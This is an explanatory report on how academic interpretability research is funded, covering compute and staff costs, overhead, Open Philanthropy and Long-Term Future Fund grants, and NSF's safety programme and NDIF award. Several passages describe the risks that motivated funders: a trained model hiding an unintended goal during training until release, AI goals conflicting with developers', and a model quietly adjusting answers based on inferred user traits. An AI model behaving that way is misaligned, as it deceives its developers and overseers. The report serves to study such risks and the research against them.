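# Who Pays for Academic Interpretability Research: Grants, Public Infrastructure and Compute

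## What interpretability research costs and how it is paid for

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI models. Developers choose how to train a large language model, but the training process sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A company can therefore sell a model that works well without knowing how it arrives at a particular reply. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its aims are both practical, such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and scientific, such as extracting new knowledge from models that predict protein structures. Both examples come from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that the safety organisation Apollo Research compiled on behalf of the foundation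 Schmidt Sciences.

AI companies do some of this research on their own models and processors. University groups depend on outside money, and often on outside computers. Since 2022 they have received support from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), government programmes in Britain and the European Union, Schmidt Sciences, AI companies, and safety funders. The safety funders say they fund this research to reduce serious risks from advanced AI. One of them is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

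### Reading and changing a model's activations

While a model processes a sentence, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that shows what researchers can do with them. The researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have reproduced a memorised phrase, or it could have computed, as an intermediate step, that Dallas is in Texas.

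To find out, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network that approximately reproduces Haiku's activations in a more readable form, and found a group of its components that become active for Texas. They then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the matching group for California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas group inside Haiku and switched on the California group, Haiku answered "Sacramento". So Haiku did reach its original answer at least partly through a Texas step, though there were also signs of a memorised shortcut. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

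Four terms describe most of the research discussed below. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The readable network in the Dallas experiment is closely related. A circuit is a set of internal components that together carry out an identifiable part of a model's computation, such as the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is false. Probes are cheap, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that they find correlations and that the model may not use the information they detect. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by making targeted changes to its activations or weights, as in the swap of Texas for California.

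All of these are white-box methods, which use a model's weights or activations. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

### What a university group must pay for

For most groups, the first expense is students. UAB School of Engineering's *Proposal Budget Resources* (2026), a guide for grant applicants at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, lists a minimum of $50,588 a year for a PhD student, which covers a $30,000 stipend, tuition and health insurance. A postdoctoral researcher costs at least $71,233. Georgia Tech College of Sciences' *Planning Proposal Budgets* lists a higher PhD stipend, $37,500 for 2026–27. At Northeastern University in Boston, whose researchers run a shared service for interpretability experiments called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a grant also pays half of each PhD student's tuition. According to Northeastern University's *Tuition on Sponsored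 Awards* (2025), that half was $15,750 in 2025–26, and applicants should budget for a 5% increase each year.

Much of the work is writing software, but engineers are harder to fund through a research grant. Academic code often stops working once the people who wrote it leave or the maintenance funding ends. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) suggests hiring research software engineers, who work alongside scientists to improve their code.

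Another cost is graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that AI models run on. A white-box experiment needs enough GPU memory to hold the whole model. Nvidia's H100, a common research GPU, has 80 gigabytes. That is plenty for a small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, but a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte.

*AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a document assistant for astronomers that runs on a single H100 GPU, and gives rental prices for the H100 as of September 2026. Specialist cloud firms charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour, while Microsoft and Amazon charged about $7 to $11. Renting one H100 day and night therefore costs $1,440 to $2,520 a month at the specialist firms and $5,040 to $7,920 at Microsoft and Amazon, excluding storage, networking and staff time. At the specialists' rates, four H100s cost between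 $69,000 and $121,000 a year, which is about as much as a postdoc or considerably more. Four is a realistic number, since a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

GPU prices also change during a grant. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, by which time on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. In March, a budget based on the October price bought about a quarter less computing than planned.

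How much computing power a group needs depends on the method. A probe takes little beyond running the model. SAEs take far more, because researchers train a separate network for each layer they study, and Sharkey and colleagues note that each of these typically has more parameters than the model itself has at that layer. Even an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries, when researchers put it into OpenAI's GPT-4, reduced the model's performance at predicting text to that of a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce such errors but take more computing power to train.

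The same experiments also increase storage needs. Suppose a model computes 4,096 numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token (a word or word fragment). At two bytes per number, saving one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes about eight terabytes.

The last expense is calls to commercial models. Researchers use these models to label features in bulk, because a dictionary with millions of entries is too long for people to read. They also use them to compare white-box methods with black-box ones.

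### Why API credits do not open a model

Companies offer their models through an application programming interface (API). A researcher's program sends text to the company's servers, which run the model and send text back. API credits are prepaid use of that service. With credits, anyone could have asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and received "Austin". But nobody outside Anthropic could have swapped the model's Texas activations for California's, because the activations would have stayed on Anthropic's servers.

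Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues explain in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) that companies keep weights secret for business or safety reasons. Commercial APIs do not provide intermediate activations either. Open-weight models have no such barrier. Using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons to a high value while the model processed "The truth is the", and the next word changed from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes three lines of code in NNsight, their software library for such experiments. Researchers cannot buy equivalent access to a closed model with API credit unless the company chooses to offer it.

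A grant of $50,000 in API credits doesn't support the same research as $50,000 of GPU time. Researchers can use credits to study how a model behaves, but to study the internal mechanisms behind that behavior they need GPUs and open weights, or the cooperation of the company that owns the model.

### The forms that support takes

A project grant pays for a specific project, which the investigator typically proposes and directs. The funder chooses among proposals, and the university signs an agreement. According to Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (2022), this agreement usually includes a statement of work, a line-item budget, financial reports, terms for data and inventions, and a requirement to return unspent money. Some sponsors specify the work themselves. Columbia University treats these awards separately because the sponsor's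 request commits the investigator to a course of action and to specific deliverables by a set date.

A gift gives the recipient much more freedom. The donor may restrict it to a broad purpose or leave it unrestricted. Stanford owes its donors progress reports and a summary of spending, but no deliverables. Columbia University bars donors from directing research or pushing it towards particular results, citing US tax rules and its own policy. A safety funder that makes a gift to a laboratory therefore has influence when it chooses the laboratory, and very little afterwards.

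Stanford University warns its staff that donors sometimes write "grant" when they mean a gift, and the University of California requires each campus to classify the money itself. A university may therefore record a payment as a gift even if the foundation lists it publicly as a grant, and the listing alone does not show how much control the funder had.

In a regrant, a donor gives a person or organisation a budget to pass on, and that intermediary chooses which project to fund. The recipient usually has to give the intermediary little more than progress updates. Regrants work well for small sums and quick decisions.

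A cooperative agreement is a US federal award in which researchers propose the project, as they would for a grant, but the agency has a continuing say in how it develops. The agency releases the money in stages. Besides filing the usual reports, researchers must show evidence of progress before they receive the next stage of funding.

A compute allocation gives a group a limited amount of time on specified processors rather than money. NSF's ACCESS programme allocates time on national research computers. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review, and applicants decide what to run. Boscoe and colleagues used an ACCESS allocation to get time on an H100. Each hour used 128 "service units" from the allocation, and they paid nothing. They credited the allocation by number in their published paper.

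API credits may come from the company that sells the model or from a funder that pays for them. The researcher designs the experiment, and whoever supplies the credits approves the request. The company's terms of service still apply to how the credits are used.

Most projects combine these forms of support. The paper that introduced NNsight and NDIF, for example, would be hard to credit to a single funder. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge an NSF award, Open Philanthropy's support for six authors, a regrant from the charity platform Manifund to a seventh, and a postdoctoral fellowship for an eighth. The computing came mainly from DeltaAI, a publicly funded cluster in Illinois.

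### Indirect costs

A university keeps part of a grant to cover buildings, power, accounting and grant administration. All projects share these, so the university cannot measure how much of the cost belongs to each one. Northeastern University and its peers recover these indirect costs, also known as overhead, by adding a percentage to the direct costs of each award.

Northeastern University's *Colleges and Universities Rate Agreement* (2026) with the US government sets an indirect cost rate of 60% for research on campus. The rate applies to salaries, benefits, supplies, services, travel and the first $25,000 of each subaward, but not to tuition or to equipment worth $5,000 or more. For an engineer with a salary of $100,000, benefits at 26.2% raise the direct cost to $126,200. The university adds 60% of that, or $75,720, so the grant pays $201,920. For a $100,000 server, the grant pays $100,000.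 The rules therefore make engineers more expensive relative to equipment, in a field that is short of engineers.

Universities charge overhead on cloud time and API calls if they book them as services. Donated credits and compute allocations carry no overhead because they bring in no money. Stanford University charges a separate infrastructure fee on gifts instead of the full overhead rate, and the University of California forbids staff to mislabel money to avoid overhead or gift fees. Private funders often set a lower limit on overhead in their calls for proposals, and the university then has to cover the difference from other sources.

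Allen and Taufer point out that overhead does not reimburse the effort that goes into unsuccessful proposals. Most NSF proposals are unsuccessful, and the share that won funding fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year.

### Two ways of choosing projects

NSF uses peer review to choose which proposals to fund. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, staff typically send a proposal to outside experts in its field, who judge its potential to advance knowledge (intellectual merit) and to benefit society (broader impacts). NSF then decides, and may also consider the balance of its portfolio or the needs of a new research area. It tries to answer within six months. In a survey in NSF's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), 61% of respondents gave more weight to intellectual merit and 5% to broader impacts. AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review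 Criteria* (2026) reports changes to the agency's structure and criteria from December 2025, too late to affect the interpretability awards of 2022 to 2024.

Neither criterion concerns whether a project would reduce a particular danger, though individual NSF calls can add their own criteria. Safety can still be one of the benefits. When NSF announced its $9 million award for NDIF, it cited uses in medicine, neuroscience and linguistics, as well as student training, and its programme director said the work would help researchers study what makes language models safe and secure.

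Safety funders choose research topics based on the risks they want to reduce. In its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, open to applicants in early 2025, Open Philanthropy described two scenarios that shaped its choice of topics. In one, AI systems with roughly human abilities, already in wide use, turn out to have developed goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the other, systems far beyond human ability defeat the techniques that kept earlier ones safe. Staff could ask applicants to connect their proposals to these scenarios. Open Philanthropy planned to decide about two months after receiving a full proposal. Deciding that quickly means relying on the judgement of a few people, and Open Philanthropy itself said that its list of topics leaned towards areas its evaluators knew.

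The same project can pass both tests. An NSF reviewer might like the Dallas experiment because it settles whether a model reasons in steps, and a safety funder might like it because a method that reveals an unstated step, such as "Texas", could one day reveal a hidden aim. The tests give different results for good science with no evident bearing on risk, and for work that bears on risk but looks narrow or speculative to a panel of specialists.

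Funders can also influence research before anyone applies. Allen and Taufer argue that where promotion depends on winning grants, faculty may reasonably pursue what is fundable over what they consider most important. Safety funders choose projects by their effect on a named risk. Their money could have drawn academics towards questions they would otherwise have left alone, or it could equally have paid for more students and GPUs in laboratories that would have studied the same things anyway.

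## Safety philanthropy's grants to interpretability researchers, 2022 to 2024

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to propose projects on AI alignment, which it defined as the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers and still try to do what the designers intended. Academics, company researchers and independent researchers had until 10 January 2022 to apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions, along with measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making models truthful and honest.

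### What the 2021 call asked for

Open Philanthropy's staff worried that training a large neural network by rewarding behaviour people like could teach it a goal its developers did not intend. The network could still behave well throughout training and pass its tests. This might happen because the difference never came up in the training examples, or because a more sophisticated system understood that it was in training and hid the goal until after its release.

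Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published *Interpretability*, the detailed brief for this part of the call, written by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Olah divided safety problems into known ones, which developers can test for and train away with human feedback, and unknown ones, which they cannot test for because nobody has thought of them. Software engineers deal with unknown problems by reading the code. Olah hoped auditors could one day do the same with neural networks, once researchers had learned to translate weights into algorithms people can understand.

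Some of the evidence came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers found neurons in it related to religion, mental health, pregnancy and physical disability. Bias research at the time focused on a few categories such as race and gender, so a standard bias test could easily have missed the other topics.

Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole. Methods had to work on widely used networks, and the effort they required could not grow exponentially with model size. They also had to be able to find algorithms the researchers did not expect. A probe alone would have failed this last condition, because a researcher has to choose in advance which property to test for.

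The goal was a long way off. The largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters. The best-understood network was InceptionV1, an image classifier, and researchers had explained roughly 30% of its neurons. One obstacle was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" such a network into a larger one in which each neuron has a single meaning. By 2023, safety funders were paying for work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are an attempt to do roughly that.

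In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed with the brief but would have leaned even further towards detailed study of tiny parts of a network. He added in a comment under Bergal and Beckstead's post that interpretability could provide compelling warnings about future risks.

Applicants wrote a proposal of two to five pages describing the steps of the project, the result they hoped for, and how that result would make AI systems less likely to take control away from people. Open Philanthropy told them to spend most of the proposal on the first two points but said it would examine the third critically. A professor could therefore propose fairly ordinary scientific work if they argued convincingly that it bore on this risk. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report.

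### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy dates the resulting awards to April 2022. They totaled $16,604,737, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, an entry in the grant database of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Six of the 24 named recipients worked on interpretability, all at universities: David Bau at Northeastern, Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. The entry gives no individual amounts.

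Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* describes a joint award to Belinkov and Bau for an "Initiative for the Interpretable Control of AI", but again gives no amount. The two groups planned tools to map, evaluate and control how language models process knowledge, which Belinkov expected to help with unexpected and potentially harmful behaviour. The Technion connected the work to AI that might surpass human abilities and to more familiar problems such as misinformation, bias and privacy.

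The table lists these two researchers' awards alongside Open Philanthropy's later grants to academic groups and to two nonprofits that supply academics with models, tools or teaching materials.

| Date | Recipient | Type | Amount | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Northeastern University (David Bau) | University | Undisclosed share of $16.6 million | Up to 2 years by default | Interpretability of deep learning systems |
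| April 2022 round, announced January 2023 | Technion (Yonatan Belinkov) | University | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Tracing and controlling knowledge in language models, jointly with Bau |
| November 2022 | Northeastern University (David Bau) | University | $562,128 | 2 years | Interpreting large language models |
| September 2023 | Northeastern University (Sam Marks) | University | $72,062, first announced as $116,072 | Undisclosed | Postdoctoral position in mechanistic interpretability |
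| November 2023 | EleutherAI (Nora Belrose) | Nonprofit | $2,642,273 | 4 years | Interpretability research and hiring |
| January 2024 | Harvard University (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | University | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Whether language models form internal models of the user and of themselves |
| May 2024 | Northeastern University (David Bau) | University | $1,095,017 | 2 years | Interpreting large language models |
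| September 2024 | Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Atticus Geiger) | Nonprofit | $737,000 | 2 years | Research, course materials and mentoring |

The three Northeastern grants with published amounts total $1,729,207. The real total is higher because this sum excludes Bau's share of the April 2022 round. Applicants in that round could ask for up to $1 million by default, so Northeastern probably received no more than about $2.7 million. Even $2.7 million would be less than a third of the $9 million that NSF awarded for NDIF, which Bau also directs.

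Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its annual support for Bau's group between the two larger grants, from about $281,000 a year in the November 2022 grant to about $548,000 a year in the May 2024 grant. Both grants have the same one-line purpose, so the public descriptions don't show what the extra money was for.

The smallest grant in the table paid for one person, Sam Marks. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* first listed the amount as $116,072, which the funder later revised to $72,062. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Marks wrote as first author with Bau, Belinkov and others, builds circuits out of SAE features. A leading machine learning conference chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Bau now lists Marks as a research scientist at Anthropic.

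EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open-weight models, received the largest grant in the table. Its models include GPT-J-6B, which the 2021 call had suggested applicants use. Open Philanthropy paid for Nora Belrose's research and for the researchers Belrose would hire. The grant runs for four years, twice as long as the university grants, which makes it easier to offer staff stable jobs. The September 2024 award to Atticus Geiger's group covered research, open-source teaching materials and a mentorship programme, according to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*.

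Together the two nonprofits received $3.4 million, or 55% of the disclosed money in the table. The universities' total is incomplete, and if Bau and Belinkov together received more than about $650,000 from the April 2022 round, universities received the larger share.

The Harvard grant has the most specific purpose. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far a language model forms internal models of the person it is talking to and of itself as a separate agent. A model of the user might consist of activations that encode an estimate of the person's age or education, which the system could use to adjust its answers without disclosing this. Olah had already asked in his brief how far models represent the emotions and beliefs of people in a dialogue. Under one definition of deception he proposed, a system is deceptive if it represents another participant and aims to persuade that participant of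 a falsehood. A system that hides its goals during training would also need some representation of itself and its situation. If researchers could find these representations, they might be able to watch for such behaviour before it caused harm.

The papers that came out of the grant are harder to identify. In 2024, Wattenberg, Viégas, Bau and others published *Measuring and Controlling Instruction Instability in Language Model Dialogs*, on how well chatbots keep to their instructions during a conversation. This is close to the question of whether a model keeps a stable idea of its own role. But the paper appeared in the same year as the grant, so the work may well have started before the grant, and Bau's publication list does not match papers to funders.

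Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants outside universities. They included $230,000 to Leap Labs for methods that work on any type of model (Open Philanthropy, *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*), $70,000 to Neel Nanda for independent research, and $50,000 to FAR AI for a collaboration with Alex Tamkin, whom Open Philanthropy already supported through a fellowship.

Open Philanthropy made these grants while it was cutting back on most technical safety research. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 count based on the public database, found $62.1 million in funding in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, excluding evaluations, which test what models can do. It projected $10.8 million for 2024. The Northeastern, Harvard and Geiger grants of 2024 total $2.8 million, about a quarter of that projection, so interpretability still had a substantial share of a much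 smaller budget.

The fall may have had causes other than a loss of interest at Open Philanthropy. Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical safety grants, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited those grants, and that the organisation had struggled to hire people with enough technical knowledge. When it looked for opportunities it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

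### Stipends and small regrants

The Long-Term Future Fund, which aims to reduce long-term risks to humanity, mostly pays individuals. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that it made 141 grants in the 11 months to March 2024 and paid out $5.36 million, or about $38,000 per grant. It accepted roughly one application in five.

Several of these grants funded early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In October 2023 the fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 to continue using SAEs to find features automatically, and gave Hoagy Cunningham $35,923 to draft a paper and do further research on the same subject. Smith had been receiving $40,000 every six months. The group found easily interpretable directions in language models' activations, and Anthropic published similar work around the same time.

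Linchuan Zhang, who wrote most of the fund's account, thought that SAE research by the independent group and Anthropic was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence to justify others building on it. Zhang found this plausible but did not feel qualified to judge. If the objection is right, the stipends still cost little, but they are weaker evidence that small grants gave the field one of its main methods.

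Some stipends connected researchers with university groups. Bilal Chughtai received $42,460 for mechanistic interpretability research mentored by Bau, and Zachary Furman received $40,000 to work in Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne. Smith later published with Bau and Marks on measuring progress in SAE research. Because the fund paid researchers directly, a university's list of sponsored projects may not show this support.

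By spring 2024 the fund had raised its bar for funding mechanistic interpretability, a change Zhang and colleagues described as mild to moderate. Its managers believed the field was getting more attention from other funders and employers, partly because of advances by the fund's grantees, and they wanted to encourage other kinds of technical safety work.

Grants on Manifund could be smaller still. In *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, Tom McGrath, formerly of Google DeepMind, asked for $10,000 to compare ways of training SAEs, release a good set for the small model GPT-2, and then move up to models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. McGrath raised $4,025, all of it for computing, including $4,000 from Nanda. Nanda thought researchers were putting too little effort into replicating and combining the new training methods, which were appearing quickly, but did not fund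 the full amount because Google DeepMind hoped to release its own SAEs.

Kunvar Thaman asked for $15,000 for *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, a project to study how SAE features combine into circuits. Marcus Abramovitch gave $8,500 for GPU time and a very small salary. Abramovitch knew Thaman personally and doubted that other funders would see Thaman's ability as clearly. The main reservation was that independent alignment researchers without a mentor lack a strong track record. A peer review panel would have found it difficult to fund the project on these grounds, and would have taken months to consider a sum that covers a few weeks or months of computing.

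### How far to trust the public records

Nanda explained the $4,000 donation in several paragraphs and disclosed two possible conflicts of interest: he had some overlap with McGrath at DeepMind, and a current mentee was collaborating with McGrath. Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the $1 million for Harvard is three sentences long, and the last only places the grant in the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Applicants to the 2021 call had to explain how their results would reduce those risks, but the public entry for that round includes none of their explanations. The Leap Labs entry is unusual in giving a reason for the decision, mainly the recommendation of an outside technical adviser.

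The descriptions are brief partly because of how Open Philanthropy produced them. According to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted the description after the organisation had approved the grant. The staff member who had investigated the grant then checked it, and sometimes the recipient did too. The published purpose is good evidence of what a grant paid for in general terms, but much weaker evidence of why one laboratory won and another did not.

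The amounts and recipients listed for a grant round can also change. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed a total of $14,459,002 for the April round. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had raised the total to $15,700,072 and added Ganguli to the interpretability recipients. The version revised in May 2025 gives a total of $16,604,737, which is $904,665 more than in March 2024, and also includes Belinkov. No public source shows how much of that increase was for Belinkov's work. The 2022 total is 13% lower than the May 2025 total.

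Later versions of the entry also omit independent researchers such as Kevin Wang, whom the first version named, so they make the round look more academic than it was. In 2023 Open Philanthropy decided to stop naming most individual recipients and edited some of its older entries.

Open Philanthropy published almost all of its grants but withheld some to protect recipients' safety, privacy or effectiveness. At the Long-Term Future Fund, 13 recipients, who received $529,819 in total, asked for no public report, and another 25 asked for anonymity. The largest grant in the fund's published list, $275,000 for an interpretability research platform for large language models, went to an anonymous recipient. Zhang and colleagues put the total for anonymous grants at $790,251, but the individual amounts they list add up to $1,008,613. The lower figure may leave out money that the fund had approved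 but not yet paid.

EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, later introduced a searchable database that lists each grant's recipient and amount with a short project summary. Its earlier reports also explained the fund managers' reasoning, but they took a lot of time to write. Adding the fund's grants to Open Philanthropy's would count some money twice, because Open Philanthropy matched donations to the fund at two to one.

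Sorting grants by subject is also unreliable. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* classified most grants by their names alone, and its author warned of errors. The title of the April 2022 round does not mention interpretability, so searching grant titles for that word would miss all six university researchers. Grant descriptions help avoid some of these mistakes, but according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving wrote summaries for most grants only until mid-2025. For later grants, outsiders often have to find out from the recipients what the money was for.

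## The National Science Foundation's awards, 2022 to 2024

Open Philanthropy also paid for academic safety research through the US government. In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for a new programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Learning-enabled systems are those with machine learning built in, such as self-driving cars or software that helps doctors choose a treatment. The programme funded little or no interpretability research. In May 2024 NSF announced a $9 million award, without a private partner, for NDIF, Northeastern's shared service for interpretability experiments. The award was far larger than any disclosed private grant in the field, and NSF and Northeastern justified it mainly on grounds other than safety.

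### A safety funder inside a federal programme

In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million over the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, on about nine awards a year. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger "synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme and recorded the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. If all of it went towards the planned $20 million, Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the budget. The $5 million is nearly three times the disclosed total of Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants to Northeastern.

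NSF staff ran the peer review, usually with three to ten outside experts for each proposal, and chose which proposals to fund. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read the proposals, the anonymised reviews and the panels' summaries. NSF also gave them information from grantees' annual and final reports. Employees of the two organisations could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

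The two philanthropies therefore had no vote on individual awards, but they may have influenced the wording of the call. NSF's list of failures that developers must prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to Open Philanthropy's worry about networks that learn the wrong goal. NSF added that safety might sometimes require new methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, to find unexpected behaviour that black-box tests would miss. Olah had made much the same argument in the brief for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. But the call from NSF has no named authors, and its own programme directors could have written these passages.

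Most of the call suited research on safety guarantees rather than interpretability. Applicants had to define safety for a whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan tests of whether the system met the definition. Synergy projects also needed an experiment on a real system. An engineer can do this for a self-driving car, for example by specifying how close it may come to a pedestrian and testing it in a simulator. A researcher studying how a language model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas has no comparable guarantee to offer. The first deadline came only three months after the call, which probably favoured groups that already worked on such guarantees.

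### What the safety programme paid for

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* summarizes each one. Nine concern robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for making learning systems reliable. The University of Virginia, for instance, planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, and then improve it. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reported that members of one University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory took part in two of the 11 projects.

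The other two projects concern generative AI. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on the output of such systems.

None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability or a model's internal workings, though summaries this short could leave out relevant work. The University of Wisconsin project, for example, could well use activations to detect data unlike anything a system has seen before. But its stated aim is detection, which can work without anyone understanding the model's computation.

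There is less evidence on the second round, but it suggests the same pattern. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes one award, which began in October 2024 and draws on control theory and formal methods. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a machine such as an aircraft within set limits, and formal methods are ways of proving that software meets a specification. After both rounds, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a meeting of the programme's investigators and other safety researchers. According to the meeting's report, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. Participants discussed interpretability as a possible way to defend language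 models against attacks, but noted that some studies still covered only toy examples.

NSF had described the programme's purpose in similar engineering terms. Michael Littman, who directed one of the three NSF divisions behind it, told Federal News Network that the challenge was to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. He also said that even experts struggled to understand what neural networks were doing, but he was discussing a different programme, on human-centred computing. It's unclear how many interpretability researchers applied to the safety programme, because NSF does not publish the proposals it declines.

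Grantees had to acknowledge both NSF and its philanthropic partners in their publications. A paper on self-driving cars may therefore credit Open Philanthropy even though NSF's reviewers and staff chose the project. Measuring safety funders' influence by counting such acknowledgements will overstate it.

NSF was already funding interpretability through its ordinary programmes. In September 2023, *Moran and Yao to study interpretability for neural language models* (2023) announced funding for Kevin Moran and Ziyu Yao to help programmers understand why AI coding tools make particular predictions. Yao later won an NSF award for early-career faculty, worth $674,100 over five years, to develop mechanistic interpretability methods, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026). That is about $135,000 a year, a quarter of the annual rate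 of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to David Bau's group at Northeastern.

### The terms of the NDIF award

Award 2408455, for NDIF, is a cooperative agreement between NSF and Northeastern that runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal award records, lists the awarding office as the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which Littman directed. But the money came from NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which supports shared computers, data and software for scientists, so NSF paid for NDIF as research infrastructure.

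The $9 million that NSF announced is a planned total. NSF first obligated, or legally committed, $1,609,400, about 18% of it. By 12 August 2025, when HigherGov's record last changed, NSF had raised the commitment to $6,191,643, or 69% of the planned total, leaving about $2.8 million. Less than a third of the four years had passed, so NSF was committing money well ahead of an even schedule.

Other large NSF awards start with much less money than the announced amount. AI Analytics' *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* lists a project at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence with an estimated total of $75 million, of which NSF had obligated $18.1 million.

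Committing money in stages limits NSF's losses if a project goes badly, but it makes the university's funding less certain. A different cooperative agreement at Northeastern, under an NSF programme for groups underrepresented in science and engineering, was due to end in July 2026. HigherGov now lists its end date as 2 May 2025, with $8.95 million obligated. As of August 2025, the NDIF agreement still had its original end date, but a laboratory that hires engineers for four years on a staged award takes some risk.

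### What Northeastern promised and who its partners are

The award abstract describes three things Northeastern planned to build. The first was a computing service that would run the largest open-weight models and let many scientists experiment on them at the same time. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* gives cost as the main reason for sharing, since it would be prohibitively expensive for every scientist to run a separate copy of a large model. Researchers would write an experiment on a laptop and send it to the service. They could study open-weight models from companies such as Meta and Mistral AI, but not ChatGPT or Gemini.

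The second was an open-source software library for inspecting and changing a model's computations. The same code was meant to run on both the shared service and a scientist's own computer, so a student could try an experiment on a small model before running it on a large one.

The third was a training programme with online modules, course materials and workshops around the country. Northeastern expected the people it trained to help colleagues at their own institutions. Its partner for this was the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges linked to the think tank New America.

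The computing partner is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* named DeltaAI as the host for NDIF. The cluster was due to open later in 2024 and triple NCSA's computing capacity for AI. NDIF's website lists Delta, another NCSA system, as the source of NDIF's computing capacity.

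NSF's record for the NDIF award shows no planned subawards, so Northeastern did not expect to pass any of the money to either partner. NSF funds the Illinois machines separately, and the title of NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* indicates one such payment. The total federal contribution to NDIF is therefore more than $9 million, but adding the full $9.8 million would overstate it because researchers in many other fields use the same machines.

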